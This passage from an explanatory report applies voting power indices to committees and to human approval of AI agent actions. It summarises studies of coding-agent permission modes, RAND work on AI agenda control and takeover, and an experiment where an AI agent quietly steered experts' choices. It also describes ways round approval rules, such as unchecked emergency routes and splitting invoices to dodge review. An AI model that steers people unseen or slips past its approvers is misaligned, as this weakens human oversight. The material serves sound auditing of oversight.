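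Napel and Widgrén conclude that the dispute over relative power in the Council matters more in theory than for the numerical results, but they warn against assuming the same elsewhere. In their model, policy has only one dimension and everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A proposer who had to guess those preferences would probably gain less.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether an index predicts who gains, because the researchers control the rule and the prize. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005), 160 students at the University of Nottingham bargained over 120 points in groups of three or four. The experiment used the same three rules as the later one by Drouvelis and colleagues, starting with the panel's own, [5; 3, 2, 2]. In each of ten rounds, anyone could propose a division of the points at any time and change it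 later, and the first division with enough votes took effect. The students were anonymous, changed groups and roles between rounds, and received cash for their points at the end.

The table compares the average earnings of the player with three votes with four predictions.

| Rule | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index | Nucleolus | Actual, all rounds | Actual, last four rounds |
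|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 51 | 72 | 80 | 120 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 51 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 45 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

Over all rounds, the veto holder under the first rule earned almost exactly what the Shapley-Shubik index predicts. This match is weaker evidence for the index than it seems, because the average combines early rounds, when many groups shared the points equally, with later rounds, when veto holders had learned to ask for more. Across all three rules, about 35 percent of groups divided the points equally among everyone in the first round and 4 percent did in the last. When veto holders made a deal with just one other player, their share rose from 77 points in the first round to 98 in the last. The veto holder's earnings had levelled off by the last four rounds, well above what both indices predict but below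 the 120 points that the nucleolus predicts.

The indices were better at predicting the direction of change. Adding a fourth player to the first rule removed the veto and raised the weaker players' average earnings from 19.7 to 27.3 points. Adding one to the second rule raised the strongest player's earnings from 46.2 to 59.7, as both indices predicted and the nucleolus did not. But under the four-player rule, the strongest player earned more than any of the four predictions, and by the end the newcomer earned less than one point per round, while both indices predict 10.

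Differences unrelated to the rule also affected the results. Under the second rule, most deals were between two players who split the points 60–60. The two players with two votes each differed only in their identification numbers, yet player 2 was in these deals more than twice as often as player 3. The procedure probably matters too. Drouvelis and colleagues used a different one, and their veto holders earned no more than about 70 points on average, although every index was the same.

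Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009), in *Power and preferences*, confirmed the basic findings in their own experiment. They also gave players preferences about coalition partners, and found that even small changes in these preferences significantly altered how much each player received. An index based only on the voting rule cannot predict this effect.

### Do payoffs follow power or votes?

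Outside the laboratory, researchers need an observable proxy for power. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, used each member state's share of the EU budget, comparing shares from 1976 to 2001 with measures of the states' needs and voting power. They attributed at least 60 percent of spending to power and the rest to the EU's declared policy aims. When they used power measures that allow governments' preferences to be correlated, the share attributed to power rose to as much as 90 percent.

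This supports the idea that having more votes brings a state more money, but it supports any particular index less strongly. The result depends on which measure of power the researchers choose, and a measure that allows more assumptions about who votes together has more ways to fit the data. States with a high index also tend to have many votes, so an index could fit well even if money depends only on the number of votes.

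Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, argue that members' expected payoffs should be proportional to their votes. In their model, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a dollar, and if the proposal doesn't get enough votes to pass, another random draw follows. The proposer keeps whatever is left after paying for support, so looks for the cheapest votes. Suppose members with one vote would each settle for 2 cents and a member with two votes wants 5. Two small members provide the same two votes for 4 cents, so proposers avoid the larger member, whose expected earnings then fall. In equilibrium, a member with twice as many votes expects twice as much money, mainly because proposers choose them as a partner more often.

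An exception arises when some members have very few votes. Everyone has the same chance of making the proposal, and that chance alone can be worth more than a small member's share of the votes. Even a dummy can expect to earn something, which contradicts every index that gives dummies zero. In the version published in 2005, Snyder and colleagues also predict that the party chosen to form a coalition will receive a disproportionate share of the prize.

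The argument depends on one member's votes being replaceable with another's. Snyder and colleagues prove their main results for very large bodies, although they find the same logic in examples with few members. Montero, in *Proportional Payoffs in Legislative Bargaining with Weighted Voting*, shows that the result need not hold in the smaller bodies found in practice, and that departures from it may be substantial. The panel is an extreme case, because no number of deputies can replace L. In the Nottingham experiment, the veto holder had 43 percent of the votes but earned 67 percent of the points.

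Coalition governments provide a test with more parties. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003) studied how European governments divided cabinet posts from 1946 to 2001. Parties with different numbers of seats can have identical roles, so the researchers converted seat counts into voting weights that describe which parties could form a majority together.

The largest recent test concerns which parties enter government, not what they receive once there. *Beyond Seat Share* (Samoilova 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, covers 626 elections in 37 democracies between 1945 and 2023 in which no party won a majority. It has 4,939 observations, one for each party in each election. In about 30 percent of them, the party joined the first government formed after the election. Samoilova first used each party's share of seats to predict whether it joined, then checked whether adding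 a power index improved the prediction.

| Predictors | Chance of ranking a party that entered government above one that did not |
|---|---|
| Seat share | 78.9% |
| Seat share and Banzhaf index | 79.7% |
| Seat share and Shapley-Shubik index | 79.4% |
| Seat share and Deegan-Packel index | 78.7% |

A coin flip would score 50 percent on this test. The Banzhaf index improves the prediction consistently, including when Samoilova counts parties that joined a later government in the same term, but by less than one percentage point. By another measure of fit, the model with the index leaves more than 82 percent of the variation unexplained. The model does not include the parties' ideologies or which party led the negotiations.

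Used without seat share, the Deegan-Packel index scored 73.1 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for the Banzhaf index. Samoilova attributes the lower score to the Deegan-Packel index counting only minimal winning coalitions, while many real governments include more parties than they need or lack a majority. About 93 percent of the parties belonged to at least one minimal winning coalition, but fewer than a third of those entered government.

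Her results justify using the Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik index as one predictor among several. The two indices have a correlation of 0.995 in her data, so the data cannot show which idea of power is right. Like the experiments and the budget study, her results concern people bargaining over something valuable, not an approver who judges each request on its merits.

### When approvers depend on the proposer

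The proposer still has agenda power over such an approver. The proposer may be a colleague or one of the AI systems that, according to the research organisation RAND, shape the options people choose between. In the budget example, L's power to refuse guarantees that L never does worse than the current budget, but only if L knows what both approval and refusal would lead to.

Suppose the manager also writes the briefing and falsely tells the panel that the project will lose all its funding unless they approve the request. L now compares 70,000 with zero and signs, although L would have preferred the current 20,000 to 70,000. D1 finds 70,000 and zero equally far from 35,000, so D1 also signs, and D2 has no reason to object. The request would pass even if the rule required all three signatures, because the extra approvers rely on the same false briefing.

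Keeping preferences private limits what a proposer can gain. Varela and Prado-Dominguez note that some defenders of the indices thought agenda power was exaggerated because models usually assume complete information. Suppose the manager thinks the most L will accept is equally likely to be 50,000 or 60,000. A request for 60,000 has an even chance of failing, which would leave the budget at 20,000, so the average result is 40,000. A request for 50,000 is certain to pass, so the manager asks for that. Privacy protects L less if the same manager submits many similar requests, because the manager learns more from each answer about what L will accept.

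L can also refuse the 60,000 request and wait for a better one. L finds 60,000 no better than the current budget, so L loses nothing by refusing as long as the current budget continues. The manager's advantage is therefore greatest when no new request can follow a refusal or when waiting would hurt L.

A right to amend would help L more than any change in the number of signatures. When the manager controls the request and everyone's preferences are known, the budget is 70,000 if one signature is enough, 60,000 under either the panel's rule or a 2-of-3 rule, and 50,000 if all three must sign. If L can amend the request, the budget is 40,000.

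## Measures of human authority in AI agent systems

Nobody appears to have published a standard Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik audit of the people who approve AI systems' actions. The closest work either scores the participants with a different formula or applies the indices to invented workflows with no real approvers. AI researchers use power indices mostly for other purposes. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), for example, compares the Banzhaf index with the Shapley value as a way of explaining an AI model's output, so the "members" are typically pieces of input data. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) does concern people's control over AI, but it uses axioms to judge methods of combining their preferences and does not count how often each person is pivotal.

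### Who must take part in an agent's action

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured authority in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. All three can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and their settings determine when they need approval. The participants are the user, the main AI assistant, any other agents it starts and, in some settings, a second model that reviews requests.

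The method starts from a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of login credentials. For each outcome, the researchers look for the *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups that can bring it about but could not if any one member left, like the minimal winning coalitions of a voting rule. In the paper's banking example, a case handler who can pay clients directly is a sufficient coalition of one. If the bank lets the handler only request payments, which a payment reviewer must approve, the only minimal sufficient coalition is the handler and the reviewer together.

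Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these coalitions. *System authority* is the fraction of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all. *Authority separation* is the smallest number of participants an outcome needs, averaged over the outcomes that are possible. *Principal authority* is an individual participant's score:

participant's authority = average over all outcomes of 1 ÷ size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant

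A participant scores 1 if they can bring about an outcome alone, 1/2 if they need one partner, and 0 if no minimal coalition includes them.

The list has 599 outcomes, ranging from file changes to software releases and business records. The researchers checked each one under 13 configurations: three of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user's approval, while two are impossible. The assistant's score is therefore (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764, and the user's is (279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.233.

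| Setting | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that need the user | User's score | User's score with a model reviewer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 597 | 279 | 0.233 | – |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 | 0.395 | 0.263 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 382 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 7 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

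The user's score of zero in OpenCode means that none of the 599 outcomes depends on the user's answer, though OpenCode may still ask for approval.

The names of the settings are a poor guide to what they do. Despite its name, Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible. The main change is that the assistant can bring about every outcome alone, compared with 53 percent of them in Ask mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode is as restrictive as it sounds, because it stops the assistant from running shell commands and leaves only 76 possible outcomes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the same 537 outcomes are possible as in its building mode, and all of them can happen without the user.

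Authority separation, the average number of participants an outcome needs, does not distinguish a human check from an automated one. Codex's Auto mode replaces the user with a reviewing model called Guardian. Authority separation is 1.467 in both Ask and Auto, although neither of the two participants in Auto is human.

Guardian scores 0.457, almost twice the user's 0.233 in Ask mode, even though each one's approval is needed for the same number of outcomes, 279. Guardian can also bring about 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which only involve reading something. A reviewer's score can therefore combine the authority to approve someone else's action with the authority to act.

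### Why a user's score can fall without any loss of control

Adding a model reviewer to Gemini CLI's default mode lowers the user's score from 0.395 to 0.263, but the user is still needed for the same 473 outcomes. The score falls because each outcome now requires three participants instead of two, so the user gets 1/3 credit for each instead of 1/2. The user can still block these outcomes, and their preventive power remains 1.

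A more serious limitation is that the formula does not reflect L's veto on the panel of L, D1 and D2. The smallest winning coalition that includes any given member has two people, so all three score 1/2. They would also score 1/2 under a 2-of-3 rule, where nobody has a veto. The Banzhaf measure, by contrast, is 3/4 for L and 1/4 for each deputy.

This matters for real agents because the main assistant in Codex or Gemini CLI can start other agents with the same authority. Suppose either of two agents can bring about an outcome, but only with the user's approval. This is the panel's rule with the user in L's place. Both agents and the user score 1/2, even though the outcome requires the user but only one of the agents.

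Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score does not make a participant indispensable. They wanted to measure what each participant can do, regardless of how many others can do the same. To show how this differs from the Shapley value, they consider an outcome that A can bring about alone and that B and C can bring about together. If the three join in a random order, A is pivotal in four of the six orders, all except the two in which B and C both join before A. B is pivotal only in the order C, B, A, and C only in the order B, C, A.

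| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Chen and colleagues' score | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value divides a total of 1, so A gets all of it if only A can bring about the outcome, but 2/3 if B and C can also do so together. Chen and colleagues keep A's score at 1 in both cases because A's own abilities have not changed. That makes sense for a security review, since an agent that can delete a company's backups alone is no less dangerous because two other agents could also delete them together.

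A's rule also has the same Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik figures as the panel's, even though A can act alone and L cannot. The new score distinguishes them, giving A 1 and L 1/2, as does Coleman's initiative power, which is 1 for A and 3/5 for L. But people usually add a human approver to an AI system so that someone can stop harmful actions, which depends on preventive power. This is 1 for L but only 3/5 for A, because B and C can approve an action without A. For this purpose, the number of outcomes that require the user is more informative than the user's score. That number is 473 of 552 possible outcomes in Gemini CLI's default mode and 279 of 597 in Codex's Ask mode.

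Chen and colleagues had another reason not to use a standard index. Agents can start and stop during a session, so an outcome might need only A at one moment and both A and a reviewer, R, at another. No single voting rule with a fixed membership covers both situations, and there is no obvious way to assign each one a probability. The researchers collect the minimal coalitions from all situations and give each participant credit for the smallest one that includes them, so A scores 1 and R scores 1/2.

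They prove that this is the only scoring method that satisfies three conditions. A participant with no opportunity to contribute gets zero, and one whose only opportunities involve k participants gets 1/k. The third and most restrictive condition is that a participant's score doesn't change when they gain opportunities that need at least as many participants as those they already have. Averaging 1/k over a participant's opportunities would violate this condition. If someone who can act with one partner gains another option that requires two partners, their average falls from 1/2 to 5/12, although they have lost nothing. The condition is reasonable for measuring what someone could do, but it rules out any measure of how often they are needed.

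### From the scores to a power index

The published coalitions do allow a rough Banzhaf calculation for Gemini CLI. Suppose the only minimal coalition for each of the 473 outcomes is the assistant and the user. The user's Banzhaf measure is then 1/2 for each of those outcomes and zero for the rest, which averages 0.395 over the full list, the same as the user's score. The two figures separate as soon as someone else joins:

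| Participants in the 473 outcomes | User's score | User's average Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and user | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Assistant, user and a required model reviewer | 0.263 | 0.197 |
| User and either of two agents | 0.395 | 0.592 |

Adding a second agent raises the user's Banzhaf measure because two agents voting by coin flip are more likely than one to produce at least one yes. This model is unrealistic for a coding agent, which asks about actions it already intends to take, so its yes is certain by the time the user sees the request. If no other approval is needed, the user's answer decides every request, and the relevant uncertainty is how carefully the user reads each one.

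No human approvers took part in the study. The researchers supplied each approval decision themselves to see what would follow. They count every reviewer as a separate participant, even one who is careless or depends on the others, and acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. A user who approves nearly every prompt would get the same score as one who refuses half.

Chen and colleagues also weight all 599 outcomes equally, however harmful each one is, and their results apply only to the product versions they tested. They may have missed some ways to bring about an outcome, so their figures for system authority are minimums, and the number of participants they report for each outcome is a maximum. An individual participant's score could be too high or too low, because a missed route might give a participant more authority or make a reviewer unnecessary.

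### Approval rules inside workflows

Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues compute the two standard indices in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*. They represent a process as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move from step to step. A step can take place once all its inputs hold enough tokens, so the diagram can show which steps must follow one another and which can run in parallel. Each step has a list of agents able to perform it. A coalition wins if its members can, between them, perform every step on at least one complete path through the process.

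In one of their examples, any of three agents can perform the first step. The process then splits into two parallel branches, and any agent can perform the step that rejoins them. Either a1 or a2 can handle one branch, but only a3 can handle the other. A coalition therefore needs a3 and at least one of the other two, which is the panel's rule with a3 as the lead. The figures also match. The Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3 for a3 and 1/6 for each of the others, and the Banzhaf index is 3/5 for a3 and 1/5 for each of the others. An organisation could create such a rule just by assigning tasks, without anyone thinking of it as a vote.

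Marino and colleagues compare the indices with two measures of their own. The *usability index* measures how much of the process an agent can carry out, dividing the credit for a step among everyone who can perform it. The *gatekeeper index* gives an agent credit for later steps that the process can reach only through a step the agent performs. In the example with two branches, the usability index is 0.403 for a3 and 0.299 for each of the others, and the gatekeeper index is 1/3 for everyone.

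The measures differ more in a process with three sequential steps, where all three agents can perform the first two but only a1 can perform the last. Both power indices assign all the power to a1, because a1 can finish the process alone and nobody can finish it without a1. The usability index assigns 0.407 to a1 and 0.296 to each of the others, because the others can perform the first two steps. Likewise, an approver may spend hours checking a proposal and still be a dummy if someone else can complete the approval without them.

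For a larger test, the researchers modelled table football, with passes and shots that succeed at different rates. A player tends to have more power when few teammates can do the same job. In a team with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, each attacker has a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.224 and each defender has 0.052. With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, the defenders have the most power, at 0.165 each.

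These results provide little evidence about approvers who exercise judgement, because agents in the model act whenever they get the opportunity, so nobody reads a request and refuses it. Marino and colleagues conclude that the power indices are unsuitable for real processes, because computing time grew exponentially as they increased the number of agents from 6 to 20. That conclusion is too pessimistic for most approval rules, which involve few enough people for a computer to check every combination.

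### Approvals that pass through several levels

Sometimes the person who signs is reporting a team's decision. An analyst can then multiply the Banzhaf measures at each level, as in the earlier example of three people who decide L's vote by majority. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) shows that this shortcut depends on an assumption that earlier researchers had not documented. The votes must be *balanced*, meaning that if one group of voters cannot win, everyone outside the group can. A majority of three is balanced, so the team says yes in exactly half of all combinations of its members' votes.

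Suppose instead that L signs only if both members of a two-person team agree. This rule is not balanced, because neither member can win alone, so L signs in one of the four combinations of votes instead of half of them. D1 is pivotal when L signs and D2 refuses, which has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. An analyst who looked only at the panel's own rule would miss the extra check a level below and report 1/4, twice the correct figure.

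Randolph and colleagues correct this with an extended index that counts the winning and losing coalitions in every group of the hierarchy. It takes longer than simple multiplication but far less time than listing every combination. In a hierarchy with three levels of votes among groups of three, 27 people vote at the bottom. A direct calculation for one of them covers about 67 million combinations of the other 26 people's votes. If all the votes are balanced, the shortcut needs four combinations at each level, or 12 in total.

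The paper applies the shortcut to Slovenia's National Council, where local councils choose some of the members, and finds that a voter in Velenje has about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana. Velenje has fewer voters (about 10,000, compared with 65,000) and a smaller local council (33 seats, compared with 45). The paper does not discuss approval of AI actions, but its correction would apply wherever a manager's signature depends on a team's unanimous agreement.

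### Tracking how many humans decide

A power index depends only on a member's role in the voting rule, so if an organisation gave D2's place on the panel to an AI system, every Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik figure would stay the same. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), models *decisive coalitions*, the groups able to settle a collective choice. It proposes measuring how these coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and, unlike a power index, who those members are. The panel's two minimal coalitions have two members each, all of them human. Putting an AI system in D2's place would leave the sizes unchanged, but one of the two coalitions would then contain only one human.

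Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people can lose influence. *Human disenfranchisement* reduces the number of people in decision-making roles. *AI enfranchisement* adds AI systems to the groups that decide. *AI agenda control* lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. On an approval panel, AI agenda control is the hardest to detect because everyone keeps their vote and the winning coalitions stay the same.

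In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, since people would not know about options that an AI system had left out. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. These measures require data on behaviour and working conditions, which an approval rule does not contain.

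*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment that shows how much an AI agent can influence a decision without having a vote. Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect used an AI coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip, unknown to the participants, determined which one the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

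Each participant had the only vote on these choices, so a power index would give the participant 1 and the agent 0. Yet the coin flip decided most of the choices. When the participants later justified their decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can steer experts on close questions, but weaker evidence that they would follow it into a clearly harmful action.

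Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to recover from it because the AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. But the formal condition doesn't require control by AI. A company whose human owner decides everything alone also meets it. Whether the end state amounts to a loss of human agency depends on who belongs to the coalition, so an auditor would need to report its members as well as its size.

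The report recommends that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right level depends on what makes a decision legitimate and reversible in each area, so the report does not propose a single number. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to monitor the composition of these coalitions over time and test whether they could restore human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose.

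Requiring at least one human in every winning coalition would let the humans together block any action, but it would not give any particular person a veto. If two people can each approve an AI system's proposal, the more careful one cannot stop an action that the other approves.

### A two-person rule in EU law

The EU's AI Act already contains a minimum of this kind. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the rule's starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it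 to December 2027 at the latest.

If the organisation assigns exactly two people, this is a 2-of-2 rule. Each person has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, a preventive power of 1 and an initiative power of 1/3, so either can stop a false match, but confirming a match requires both.

The words "at least two" allow a weaker rule. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, independently of the others. Two checkers who must both agree let through 1 percent. If the organisation assigns three checkers and accepts confirmation from any two, 2.8 percent get through, because two mistaken checkers can outvote one who is right.

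Requiring the checkers to verify matches separately matters as much as the number of checkers. If the second checker repeats the first one's answer, the error rate returns to 10 percent, even though two people have signed. Working separately prevents copying, but it does not make their errors fully independent, since both may be looking at the same blurred photograph.

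## A worked audit of a panel that approves AI actions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, prepares payments and sends them to the panel of L, D1 and D2 for approval. Under the company's written policy, any two of the three can approve a payment, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. The directors wanted all three to have an equal say and no payment to depend on one person alone. The company is invented, but most of its faults have real counterparts, mainly in blockchain networks, where outsiders can often read the approval rules.

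To check whether the directors got what they wanted, an auditor would list the kinds of action the agent can take and find the rule that actually applies to each. The auditor would then compute each approver's figures, compare them with the intended ones, and repeat the calculation under other assumptions. Finding the rules can take much longer than the arithmetic, which takes minutes.

### Listing the kinds of action

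The agent can pay invoices of up to 500 dollars without approval but needs the panel's approval for larger ones. It can also update a supplier's bank details, which the policy does not mention. If nobody checks those updates, payment for a genuine invoice that the panel approved may still go to the wrong account. The company's IT administrator can add and remove approvers, and so can get around D1 and D2 by replacing them. Changing the approvers therefore needs its own approval rule.

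Scroll, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, shows how an incomplete list can lead to harm. Software upgrades needed signatures from nine of the 12 members of its Security Council. But Scroll's team could still adjust fees by another route, according to *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), a review by L2BEAT, which assesses such networks. Over six days the team raised two fee multipliers, and users paid far too much. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from such abuse, but it had not been assigned to monitor fees and lacked the tools to do so.

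*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist that would also suit a payment panel. The paper is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals with blockchain tokens. The checklist covers who can make proposals, who votes and on whose behalf, how many votes a proposal needs, what can delay an approved decision, who has emergency powers, and which outside services the organisation depends on.

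### Finding the rule in force

In the company's payment software, only L can release money from the bank account, and the software counts L's release as L's signature. Even if D1 and D2 both sign a payment, it isn't made unless L releases it. A payment therefore needs L and at least one deputy, which gives L a veto that the directors never discussed. L's Banzhaf measure is 3/4, and each deputy's is 1/4.

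The software also has an emergency route that lets L mark a payment as urgent, release it alone and tell the deputies the next day. The software doesn't check whether the payment is urgent, so L can use this route whenever the deputies refuse. L's measure therefore rises to 1 and each deputy's falls to 0, which makes both deputies dummies, however many payments they sign.

Neither setting would have done this by itself. If the software had followed the written policy, L could have approved a payment alone through the emergency route, but D1 and D2 could still have approved one together. The measures would have been 3/4 for L and 1/4 for each deputy. An auditor has to combine all the routes to an action before counting swings, because a group that can use any one of them can approve the action.

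Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, had a similar problem. L2BEAT's *Constitutional AIP*, a proposal that Arbitrum's token holders voted on in January 2024, describes two ways to upgrade the network. An upgrade with nine of 12 signatures took effect immediately, while one with seven took effect after 13 days. The nine-signature group was supposed to stop malicious upgrades by the seven-signature group, but both groups were the same 12 people. Once seven had agreed on an upgrade, only five remained to oppose it. L2BEAT concluded that the network's security depended on the seven-signature rule. In the coin-flip model, each member could stop 55 percent of approvals under a 9-of-12 rule but only 29 percent under a 7-of-12 rule. About 84 percent of the votes favored raising the lower threshold to nine.

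Taiko and Optimism, two blockchain networks, have safer emergency routes than the company does. At Taiko, an ordinary upgrade needs five of nine council signatures and then waits through a delay in which token holders can veto it. An emergency upgrade skips the delay but needs seven signatures. At Optimism, a foundation can quickly pause the network by itself, but the pause expires after six months and the council can lift it sooner. The company could require all three signatures for urgent payments, or let L act alone to stop payments but not to release them.

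Delegation can have the same effect as an emergency route. If D2 lets L sign on D2's behalf during a holiday and nobody cancels the permission, L can supply both signatures. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how an attacker exploited such a leftover permission. The company Sky Mavis controlled four of the Ronin network's nine approval keys, too few to authorise withdrawals, but another organisation had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. That arrangement had ended months before the attack, and nobody had revoked the access.

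An auditor should therefore count people rather than accounts. In *The Stages Framework*, L2BEAT counts signing addresses that belong to the same entity as one, then calculates how many separate entities an approval needs. The opposite error is to credit someone with votes they do not cast. *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power* finds that, even among investment institutions that vote, the average one votes only 77 percent of the shares it reports.

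Time limits can change how a missing vote counts. Suppose the software counts a deputy's vote as a yes if the deputy has not answered within 48 hours. When a deputy is on holiday, L can then approve payments that nobody else has looked at. On Arbitrum, a missing vote counts against a veto. The council can veto an upgrade that token holders have approved, but a minority of its members can prevent the veto by not taking part, and nobody can tell whether they objected to the veto or were unavailable.

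### Adding an AI reviewer

Suppose the company closes the emergency route, restoring the rule that L and a deputy must sign, and then adds a second AI system to review payments. The company could accept the reviewer's signature in place of a deputy's. L would then be pivotal unless both deputies and the reviewer refuse, so L's measure would be 7/8. D1 would be pivotal only if L signs and D2 and the reviewer refuse, so D1's measure would be 1/8. By symmetry, D2 and the reviewer would also have 1/8 each.

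Alternatively, the company could require the reviewer's signature on every payment, in addition to L's and a deputy's. The reviewer then has the same role as the security officer in the earlier example, so L and the reviewer have 3/8 each, and each deputy again has 1/8.

The deputies have the same figure in both arrangements because each adds one condition for D1 to be pivotal. Before the company added the reviewer, D1 was pivotal if L signed and D2 refused. Now the reviewer must also refuse in the first arrangement or sign in the second, and both are equally likely because the vote is treated as a fair coin flip. L's figures differ because an alternative reviewer gives L one more possible partner, while a required reviewer can make L's signature useless by refusing. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of arrangement *replication* of authority and the second *separation*.

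The deputies' figures are the same under both arrangements, but their power to block payments differs. If the AI reviewer is an alternative to the deputies, L and the reviewer can approve a payment without either deputy, and D1 could have stopped only one of the seven winning coalitions by refusing. If the reviewer is required, D1 could have stopped one of three, the same fraction as before the reviewer was added. Requiring the reviewer protects the deputies' power to block, but a technical failure of the reviewer would stop all payments.

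Some AI systems can already sign transactions. Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* reviews transactions from accounts that need several signatures. According to Gnosis, it can sign a transaction that it classifies as safe and block a malicious one by submitting a rejection. An auditor would need to check whether the other signers could still reach the threshold without it, since under a plain k-of-n rule one signer's refusal often doesn't stop a transaction.

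### Whether the proposing agent counts

A payment reaches the panel only if the first AI agent proposes it. Counting the agent as a required member gives the same figures as counting the required reviewer did: 3/8 each for the agent and L, and 1/8 for each deputy. But as with the coding agents, the agent has already said yes to any request L sees, so among payments that reach the panel, the figures are still 3/4 for L and 1/4 for each deputy.

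An agent that only proposes payments is better left out of an audit of the human approvers. Nobody knows how many payments the agent considered and rejected, so there is no basis for assuming that it proposes a payment with probability one half. The auditor should separately describe the agent's agenda power over the amount, the supplier and the explanation.

*Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from the blockchain account provider Safe, recommends making the AI agent one of the signers whose signatures count towards the approval threshold. In its example, an agent and two people share an account that needs two of three signatures. The agent signs each payment it proposes, so either person can complete the approval alone.

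This change leaves each person's Banzhaf measure at 1/2. That is the value under the 2-of-3 rule, and it is also the value once the agent has signed, because each person is then pivotal when the other refuses. But neither person can now stop a payment that the other approves. If each of them independently approves 10 percent of harmful payments, 19 percent get through, compared with 1 percent if both had to sign. An auditor should count the agent as a member here and also report the rule that remains after it has signed.

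Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes an account with two agents and two people as signers, any two of whom can approve a payment. All four have a Banzhaf measure of 3/8, but the two agents can approve and carry out a payment without any human. This is deliberate, because Safe intends one agent to check the other. A company that wants to require human approval would have to change the rule, because adding human signers at the same threshold would still let the two agents act alone.

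Some organisations give an AI system a formal vote alongside the human members. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI system called SKAI as a member of its board (*First in the Region*, 2025). Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) that SKAI can vote on the fund's strategic and financial decisions. A calculation of the directors' power would have to include SKAI, since its vote can create or prevent a majority.

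### Payments that nobody approves

L's measure of 3/4 applies only to payments that come before the panel. L has no influence over payments small enough to need no approval. If those make up nine in ten payments, L's average over all payments is 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075, and each deputy's is 0.025. An auditor who reported only the 3/4 would greatly overstate how much of the agent's activity L controls.

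The average depends on how the auditor weights the payments. If the small ones account for only 5 percent of the money, L's average per dollar is 0.95 × 3/4, or about 0.71. Both averages are useful, because the one per payment reflects how often the agent acts without approval and the one per dollar reflects how much money is involved. Neither accounts for an agent that splits a 4,500-dollar invoice into nine payments of 500 dollars to avoid the panel. A daily limit on the agent's total spending would prevent most of this. Safe offers a setup that gives an agent a spending limit.

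### Repeating the calculation

The last step is to check which results change when the approvers do not vote by coin flip. The table compares the coin-flip figures with the figures when the people and the reviewer each sign 90 percent of payments, independently of one another.

| Rule | Coin flips: L, each deputy, reviewer | 90% approval: L, each deputy, reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy, any two of three | 1/2, 1/2, – | 0.18, 0.18, – |
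| L and a deputy | 3/4, 1/4, – | 0.99, 0.09, – |
| L alone, through the emergency route | 1, 0, – | 1, 0, – |
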